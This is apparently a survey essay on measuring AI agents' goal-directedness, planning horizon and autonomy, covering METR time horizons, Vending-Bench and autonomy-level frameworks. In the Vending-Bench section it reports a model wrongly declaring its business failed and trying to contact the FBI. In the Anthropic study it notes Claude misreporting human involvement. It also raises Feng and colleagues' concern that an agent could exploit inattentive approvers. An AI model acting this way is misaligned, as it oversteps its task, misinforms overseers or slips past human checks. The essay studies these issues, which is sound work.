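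Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to take a model's beliefs into account by reading them from inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with downloadable weights, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to rely on quirks of the layout.

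Objects that looked like goals distracted the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then reconstructed the model's own map of the maze using a probe, a small program that converts a model's internal activity into something readable. The probe identified roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly. The map usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions but was vague about walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many of the wrong moves may therefore have been sensible given the model's inaccurate picture of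 the maze.

This is suggestive, but some of those moves could match by chance, since there are only four directions. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real maze did, which would be surprising if the map exactly captured the model's internal representation of the maze. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which picks a single location for the goal even when the model's representation of it is diffuse. Altering the model's internal activity did not reliably change its moves either, so they have not yet shown that this map guides its behaviour.

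### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes beliefs and goals in the same mathematical language. *Math for AI safety* explains that a goal can take the form of a probability distribution. For example, a mouse that wants cheese could act as if it expected to find cheese with probability 0.99. The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, so finding cheese has a surprise of about 0.01 bits and finding none, about 6.6 bits. Updating a belief and choosing an action then both minimise quantities calculated from surprise.

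*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of that name to diagnose agency in AI systems. The paper's agents have beliefs about the hidden state of the world and preferences about what they will observe. They choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which favours plans that lead to preferred observations or reduce uncertainty. A researcher can inspect each of these quantities and trace an action back to the belief and preference behind it.

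Wilson and colleagues simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or look at a cue, and may find cheese or receive a shock. They change the agent's model of the maze to create versions with zero, intermediate and high agency, and report that empowerment distinguishes them. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next.

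Empowerment concerns how much a system could change, so it is closer to efficacy and does not measure goal-directedness. If turning left and turning right reliably lead to different places, a mouse that tosses a coin to decide still has one bit of empowerment, but its MEG for reaching the cheese is 0. This limitation may not matter to Wilson and colleagues, who argue that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough to define agency.

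The method is most convincing for systems with explicit beliefs and preferences. Researchers cannot read these directly from a language model, so they would have to infer them from behaviour or internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do.

### Whether any behaviour can have a goal

The oldest objection to these measures is that any behaviour fits some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C. An observer could say that this is its goal, or even that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. Research on inferring goals from behaviour similarly finds that a utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with anything a system does, because no action is better than any other.

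MEG handles the zero utility function well because it requires a goal to predict behaviour, not just be consistent with it. The zero utility function values every outcome equally, so it gives no reason to expect one action over another. It therefore predicts no better than random guessing, and the score is 0.

Goals that an observer tailors to the behaviour are harder to deal with. For example, the goal "make exactly the moves that this system made" predicts the system's moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring researchers to define goals in terms of outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, rather than actions. They mention that a researcher could instead penalise complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues' framework can do this by giving goals with long descriptions a low starting probability.

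Restricting the outcomes works well for a mouse but takes more thought for a language model, whose actions are text. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A researcher would have to choose an outcome the text affects, such as whether a customer gets a refund or whether a program runs.

### Dependence on the observer's choices

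The score depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses. The mouse that always turns right scores 0 bits for reaching the cheese but 1 bit for reaching the right-hand square, while these scores are reversed for the mouse that always follows the cheese. Neither mouse has a single level of goal-directedness across all goals, and a researcher who didn't test for the right-hand square would miss what the first mouse was doing.

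Abel and colleagues argue that this problem affects agency as a whole. Using conditions largely taken from Barandiaran and colleagues, they say an observer must make four choices before deciding whether something is an agent: where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

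Where to draw the agent's boundary is a practical problem for systems that rely on saved files for memory, such as Claude Code. The model and its files together may pursue a task for weeks, while the model alone does not.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It proposes judging agency by how a system processes information, and attributes agency only to systems that do the highest of three classes of processing. But a researcher who applies this test still has to decide which parts belong to the system and what counts as information from outside, so the boundary problem remains.

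A measurement can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, but everyone who uses the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the mouse, its options and the cheese should calculate the same MEG. Abel and colleagues are open to choosing frames by how well those frames predict or explain behaviour, as Dennett's approach suggests.

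Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food. An experimenter could swap the cheese for bread to distinguish some of these possibilities, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

Their other main reason concerns systems that respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The rival may be reasoning about the other mouse in the same way, so the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious limitation for companies that run many AI agents together, though it counts against the available methods more than against the idea that each agent has goals.

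### Predicting behaviour in new circumstances

The intentional stance is valuable for safety mainly because observers could use it to predict what a system will do in untested situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that such predictions are limited even if the observer knows the system's goal and the system pursues it perfectly.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and always aims for the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. According to one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. According to the other, the first treatment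 would succeed in 80% and the second in 40%.

The AI's choice of treatment would depend on which model it had learned, and its past behaviour does not reveal which one that is. Bellot and colleagues also worked out when an observer can at least rule out some choices, which is generally easier if the new circumstances were already common in the data. In the medical case, testing the AI on patients whose blood pressure had been fixed by the second drug could help, but watching it treat additional ordinary patients would not.

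## Planning horizon and goal complexity

Two systems can pursue the same goal equally firmly even though one looks a minute ahead and the other a year. Researchers use "long-term planning" for at least four different quantities:

- The training horizon is how far ahead the consequences lie that a system's training rewards.
- The planning horizon is how far ahead the consequences lie that the system takes into account when choosing what to do.
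- Running time is how long the system keeps working.
- Task length is how long a skilled person would take to do the same task.

### How the four come apart

Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery can either deliver one parcel now for 5 points and then stop, or recharge now and deliver two parcels in the next step for 10 points. In reinforcement learning, designers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so recharging is worth 10γ points. If γ is 0.9, recharging is worth 9 points and the robot learns to recharge. If γ is 0.4, recharging is worth 4 points and the robot learns to deliver the single parcel.

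The robot that learned to recharge may follow the rule "recharge when the battery is low" without predicting any deliveries. Its planning horizon would then be zero, even though its training rewarded later consequences. The same could be true of a recommender system that a company trains to keep people using an app for months.

Language models can show the opposite pattern. In the first stage of training, engineers score a model only on how well it predicts the next word. Yet when a user asks the finished model for a ten-year plan to pay off a mortgage, it can change the first year's payments to avoid a shortfall in the eighth.

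Running time is also distinct from planning horizon. A chess program may search 20 moves ahead in a game that lasts ten minutes. A program that checks a website every minute and sends an alert if it isn't working can run for months without planning ahead.

Those checks would each take a person a few seconds, and together they do not make one very long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide from a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A single long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

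The planning horizon is the hardest of the four to measure. A programmer can look up how deep a chess program searches, but a language model has no such setting. Researchers could adapt Kenton and colleagues' test for agents by changing only a distant consequence and checking whether the present choice changes. For example, they could ask a coding agent to build a customer database and, in half the trials, add that the company expects a hundred times as many customers in two years. If the agent builds a different database in those trials, it is taking the two-year forecast into account. If it doesn't, it may have ignored the forecast or judged that the same design would still work.

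### Levels of goal complexity

Some definitions of an agent stress planning far ahead, while others require only that a system meet its designer's objectives, however long that takes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the crucial characteristic is the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. They compare a complex goal to a large maze with many steps, many choices at each junction, and some actions that have to happen in parallel. A search drone that must cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards has a more complex goal than one that must only cover ground.

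Their scale has six levels.

| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal, so it is not an agent | None |
| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | A document summariser |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo |
| GC.3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
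| GC.4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be difficult themselves | Waymo car |
| GC.5 | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit, and interprets underspecified objectives | None |

ChatGPT-3.5 does not fit its level very well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it at GC.3, which is defined by breaking goals into subgoals, because it responds sensibly to complicated requests. But they also say it lacks the reasoning needed to break sufficiently complex requests into subtasks. The chatbot could produce an answer that covers several subgoals without having separated them, and the scale does not make clear whether that is enough for GC.3.

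GC.5 combines the ability to interpret vague requests with the ability to generate goals, but a system can have one without the other. Language models interpret vague requests every day, generally to serve a goal a user has set. A system that interpreted such requests well but never generated its own goals would have no obvious place on the scale.

### Formal measures of complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to make these judgements more exact. The simplest is plan length, the number of steps a goal requires. That number depends on what counts as a step, since booking a flight could be one step or twenty. Plan length also gives too much weight to repetition. Addressing 500 envelopes takes more steps than choosing a treatment for a patient with two conflicting illnesses, but it involves almost no trade-offs.

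Another option is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. For a goal g,

K(g) = min { length of p : program p outputs g }.

No algorithm can calculate K(g), the length of the shortest description of a goal g, for every goal, although compressing a description gives an upper limit. A bigger problem is that K measures how hard a goal is to state, which can differ greatly from how hard it is to achieve. Winning at Go can be hard, but the rules and the instruction to win fit on a page, so K is small. Copying out a list of 10,000 random telephone numbers is easy for any computer, but the goal has a much larger K because the list is hard to compress.

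Shannon entropy, which measures unpredictability, has a similar weakness. If a user is equally likely to ask for any one of eight errands, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. It is still 3 bits if the eight requests are to found different companies, because entropy depends only on how likely each request is, not on how hard it is to carry out.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also draw on computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the problems get larger. Roughly, the class P contains problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly even when they are large, such as putting a list in order. NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution reasonably quickly, such as a plan for fitting every box into the vans. They associate GC.1 with P, GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, and GC.5 with problems that no algorithm can solve in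 every case.

These complexity classes can't separate GC.3 from GC.4, and every problem in P is also in NP. They also fit Go badly, because AlphaGo is only at GC.2, yet working out which player can force a win on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem in NP. More fundamentally, a complexity class describes how difficulty grows across a whole family of problems, so it is little help in rating one goal, such as organising a conference in May.

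Plan length is the most promising of these measures if researchers express it in human effort instead of steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose doing so and cite the METR research that introduced the time horizon metric.

### How METR measures the time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Despite the name, METR does not mean how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and how long people leave them unattended is a separate question. The measurement has four steps:

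1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so two people who take one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4), or two hours.
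3. It puts each model in a scaffold and runs it six times on every task.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means its success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is ½, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

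*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a 50% chance of completing a task of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance of completing one of 25 minutes. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes about 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57, and α is about 4.0. An eight-hour task is 1.8 doublings beyond 137 minutes, so the curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing one.

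### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR (2026) later put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, at 60 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

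METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months for models released between 2019 and 2025. The increase from one hour to 27 hours since March 2025 is about 4.75 doublings, or roughly one every 4.2 months. The pace has therefore probably increased, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

The growth is better established than the exact number of hours. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The lengths of long tasks are especially uncertain because paying people to do them is expensive. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised set that were at least eight hours long, and estimated the length of the rest.

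ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. For a 27-hour estimate, the true horizon could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

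Equal increases on the graph may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again for longer tasks.

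### Reliability and messy work

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at over two hours for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, and extending the same curve to 99% gives about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

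Failures are also more predictable than a 50% success rate implies. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks fell into each group could rely on the model for the two-hour jobs it always completes and never give it those it always fails, since retrying them would not help.

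METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people METR times know little about the project, as new employees would. Agents do worse when the work is messier, or when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

The gap persists in newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Still, a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not mean that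 a model can replace an employee for 27 hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI time horizons are much shorter on real work than METR's data suggest. Its figures imply 80% horizons on real work of roughly 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with 26.7 hours in an extrapolation from METR's data. That extrapolation predicts time horizons from a separate index of AI capabilities, so prediction error may account for part of the difference. Workplace requests can also be unclear or impossible, in which case a skilled person might fail too. The comparison is still good evidence that time horizons depend heavily on the kind of work.

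### Whether success comes from planning

A long time horizon is only indirect evidence of a long planning horizon. A programmer might spend most of an eight-hour task reading about an unfamiliar tool, while a model that learned about the tool in training could write the program immediately. METR similarly attributes agents' speed partly to the fact that they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. In such cases, the model's knowledge replaces hours of human work, and the model may do very little planning.

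A task with many dependent steps may not require much foresight. An agent could debug a complicated system by fixing each error as it appears, provided it remembers what it has already tried. To find out whether planning contributed to an agent's success, researchers would need tasks on which the obvious first step leads to failure much later. An agent that reacted only to the latest problem would do badly on such tasks, however much it knew.

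### Coherence over long runs

Because agents work faster than people, an agent may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 27, so success is weak evidence that it could keep working sensibly for weeks. Sustained work depends on temporal coherence, which for Lassiter and Bent includes consistent intent as well as memory. Small error rates also compound over long tasks. An agent with a 0.1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 steps.

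Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests planning over a long horizon by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to order stock, set prices and keep the machine full. Each decision is easy, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

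Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot its orders, and it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. A longer planning horizon might not have helped much either, since running a vending machine rarely requires planning more than a few weeks ahead. The agents needed to keep track of what had already happened and recover from small mistakes. Today's models are much more capable than those in the original test, so its results are a better guide to the ways long runs can fail than to how often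 they fail now.

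## Autonomy as what a system can do and what it is allowed to do

An agent might be able to run a vending machine for a year without help but still need its owner's approval for every order. Whether it counts as highly autonomous depends on whether autonomy means the ability to work without help or permission to do so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word to mean ability, as do Lassiter and Bent. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The owner's rule would lower the agent's autonomy under their definition, but not necessarily under the other two.

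Robotics researchers drew the same distinction before language-model agents existed. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed. Because a failure would have been so costly, a large team of engineers controlled them closely. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite mistake is over-trust, in which people let a machine act freely in a situation it can't handle.

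Feng and colleagues hold that the developer decides what an agent is permitted to do, regardless of what it is able to do. Companies treat employees in much the same way. A junior accountant may be able to approve a payment but lack the authority to do so. If Feng and colleagues are right, testing what a model can do will not show how autonomous it will be in use.

### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

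The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Their original table was three pages long, and later writers usually condense it. Applied to a program that pays a company's bills, the ten levels are roughly these:

1. An employee does everything.
2. The program lists all the options.
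3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the employee approves.
6. It gives the employee a limited time to object, then pays.
7. It pays without asking, then always informs the employee.
8. It pays and informs the employee only if asked.
9. It pays and informs the employee only if it calculates that it should.
10. It makes every decision and ignores the employee.

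The program could choose exactly the same payments at level 4 as at level 10. From level 4 upwards, the levels differ mainly in whether the employee can stop a payment and whether they find out about it. The upper part of the scale therefore mostly describes what the program is allowed to do.

A single level can also hide how people and machines divide a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits automation into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The bill-paying program might read every invoice and check it against the company's orders without help, recommend which ones to pay, and leave the transfers to an employee. Its automation would be high for the first two functions, moderate for the choice and low for the payment.

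Car makers and regulators more often use the six levels of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents.

| Level | Cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The system can act only as its principal dictates |
| 1 | One automated system assists the driver | The system does one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest |
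| 2 | Several automated functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged | The system does a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control |
| 3 | The car handles all the driving in some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over | The system does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions |
| 4 | The car needs no driver in some conditions | The system does every task in some circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others |
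| 5 | The car needs no driver in any conditions | The system does every task without oversight |

Both scales combine ability with supervision. The level 2 description of an AI agent, for example, covers what the system can do and what its principal must do. This causes few problems for cars, where a driver usually has to stay engaged because the car might fail. But a company may supervise a very reliable agent because the law requires it or one mistake would be ruinous. The agent's ability might then fit A.4 while its supervision fits A.2.

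Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also advise against full autonomy (A.5) unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its aims are robustly aligned with people's, and its capabilities are significantly limited. Here they treat full autonomy as something people grant, although they define autonomy as something a system has.

### Giving ability and permission separate scores

Morris and colleagues (2024) rated AI systems by performance and generality, and paired these levels of capability with levels of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) summarises their work as treating autonomy as a separate choice about deployment. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy practical, but people may still prefer a lower level. Feng and colleagues emphasise that a powerful model can be useful at every level of autonomy.

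Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with a user who asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. As a consultant, the user comments on a plan the agent has made and carries out, but may be unable to edit the results directly.

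The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential step. An observer can read a log of the agent's work and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise change what it does. All five versions use the same model and tools.

These levels measure how independently an agent works, not how much it could do with its tools. An agent that can use only a calculator might run without supervision, while one with access to a computer might consult its user constantly. Feng and colleagues rate the calculator agent as more autonomous, even though it can do far less.

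In July 2026, researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil published *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework with one scale for capability and another for permission. Its permission levels, labeled A1 to A5, are different from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.1 to A.5.

| Capability | Highest permission |
|---|---|
| C1: returns results when someone calls it | A1: performs single tasks on request |
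| C2: reasons well enough to advise people | A2: gives advice, but people carry it out |
| C3: completes tasks that people define | A3: acts under supervision |
| C4: plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | A4: pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| C5: can run an entire operation | A5: makes and carries out decisions under policies that people set in advance |

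Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which determines the highest permission they can consider. They then assess the risk and choose a lower permission if necessary. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, developers must redesign the system.

ExxonMobil applied the framework to a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each component rates C3, but a supervising program combines them to diagnose and fix problems, so the whole system rates C4. The company allows it only A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. A person therefore approves consequential repairs.

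A second system helps oilfield engineers, who must review about 20,000 reports a year. It rates C3 but may only give advice, because its conclusions require engineering judgement and mistakes can be permanent. For example, engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

These cases show that a company can use the two scales to explain its decisions, but not that independent reviewers would assign the same levels or that the restrictions prevented any accidents. Zheng and colleagues plan to study how level assignments vary as more applications go through the process.

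### Measuring autonomy through assistance or code

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by how much help an agent needs. In an assisted evaluation, researchers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, they rate it level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who can give advice, and so on. The agent's rating depends on the least user involvement it needs to reach that success rate.

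This would be a useful test, but it cannot separate ability from permission. Suppose one agent can do a job perfectly, but its developer makes it wait for approval before sending anything. A second agent has no such restriction but keeps choosing the wrong file until a user rejects its choice. Both would fail alone and succeed with an approver, so both would be rated level 4. Researchers could tell them apart by repeating the test without the approval requirement.

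Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring the code in an agent's scaffold, without running the agent, for attributes related to the agent's impact and to human oversight. An inspector might check, for example, whether the code lets the agent send messages and whether it pauses for consent first. Inspecting the code costs less than a live test and avoids the risk that the agent will do damage during one.

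Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how users and agents interact. An inspector can tell from the code that an agent must ask before deleting a file, but not whether the person who clicks "yes" has looked at the file's name. The inspector would also miss permission granted outside the code, such as a manager's instruction to accept everything.

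### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic studied what agents are allowed to do in practice, using data from Claude Code and from agents that customers had built with its models. For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. For customers' agents, they could see only individual tool calls, such as running a piece of code. They sampled 998,481 of these and had Claude classify them, because privacy rules prevented people from inspecting the data.

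The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in late September 2025. That threshold rose to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, whereas improvements in ability alone should have produced a jump with each new model. This suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. However, a gradual switch to each new model could also smooth out the jumps.

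Approval settings measure permission more directly. By default, a Claude Code user has to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experience probably increased users' trust, but people who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

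Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a user who switches on automatic approval may still be supervising closely. The figures don't measure how many mistakes either group missed.

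Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled. Staff gave the agent more freedom as it became more successful, so ability and permission did not change independently in this case.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, whereas only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures human working time, not the agent's.

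A short turn is also poor evidence of restricted permission, because a turn ends when the agent finishes its work. A user who asks for a small correction and gets it in 45 seconds hasn't restricted the agent. A better test of the overhang would compare results from similar users given the same tasks but different approval settings. The conclusion is plausible, particularly given how many users keep manual approval on, but the study doesn't establish how large the overhang is.

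The data also come from a single company and mostly cover programming, where people can test the results. Lawyers or doctors might take much longer to trust an agent whose mistakes are harder to spot. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 73% of tool uses. The true share may be lower, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

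### Whether permission is really a separate choice

Permission makes little difference if a system is too weak to use it. A coding agent that is allowed to work all night could still get stuck after ten minutes. People can hold back a capable system by requiring approval, but removing that requirement won't make a system succeed at work it can't do. Zheng and colleagues therefore cap permission at the level of capability.

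Their cap is too strict for simple jobs. A thermostat would rate C1 at most, so it could act only when someone asks, yet thermostats safely run by themselves. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get more freedom if its scope is tightly constrained, but their table does not allow for this. The ability a system needs depends on the task, so the same program might warrant full permission for one job and none for another.

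An agent may also act less autonomously than it is allowed to. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and most commonly, in 35% of cases, to offer the user a choice between approaches. Two agents with identical permissions could therefore need very different amounts of human attention because their developers trained them differently.

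It would be more troubling if people kept the power to refuse but stopped using it. Feng and colleagues worry that bored or distracted approvers will consent to everything, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this. They present both concerns as open questions and offer no data on how often this happens.

If an agent requests approval 200 times in a day and each request takes a minute to check properly, the approver needs three hours and 20 minutes. An approver who clicks "yes" after five seconds each time finishes in about 17 minutes. The permission setting is the same in both cases, but the second approver is barely supervising the agent.

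Anthropic found some signs of this pressure among its customers' agents. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool uses for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. In a sample of their interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections.

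Fewer, better-chosen requests for human review might help. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, where an agent always stops, from an escalation, where it stops because it is uncertain or has reached the limit of its authority. For example, a benefits office could require an official's signature on every final decision (a checkpoint) and let an agent handle routine paperwork unless the documents conflict (an escalation). The checkpoint works even if the agent is confidently wrong, but the escalation depends on the agent recognising a problem.

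Safin and Balta also doubt that developers can choose a system's autonomy without considering what else it can do. The less people supervise an agent, the fewer of its errors they can correct, so it should have less power to make lasting changes. An agent that monitors new laws and posts summaries could run almost unattended, while one that files legal documents should wait for a person's instruction. This is sensible advice about which combinations are safe, but it doesn't show that developers can't build the dangerous ones.

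Companies may also change the setting developers first chose in order to save money. Each approval takes some of an employee's paid time, and that expense is easier to see than the accident the approval might prevent. Bradshaw and colleagues report that military research on autonomy aimed partly to reduce staffing, since salaries are the largest cost of running many complex systems. The US Navy, for example, hoped more autonomous machines would let it operate large ships with smaller crews. A company could face similar pressure if its competitors had stopped paying for human approval.

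Pressure can also work against autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, found that the military was underusing proven functions such as automatic landing, partly because operators did not trust the machines. Fear of blame can also keep a person in charge long after a machine has become reliable. People can change what a system is allowed to do, but competition, trust and the system's record all influence what they choose.

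### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board also reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had paid for. It concluded that they were "not particularly helpful" to designers and even counter-productive, because they focused on the computer instead of how the computer and its operator work together. The levels also wrongly implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission. A military drone might fly to its destination automatically while a person controls its camera and decides how to respond to what it shows.

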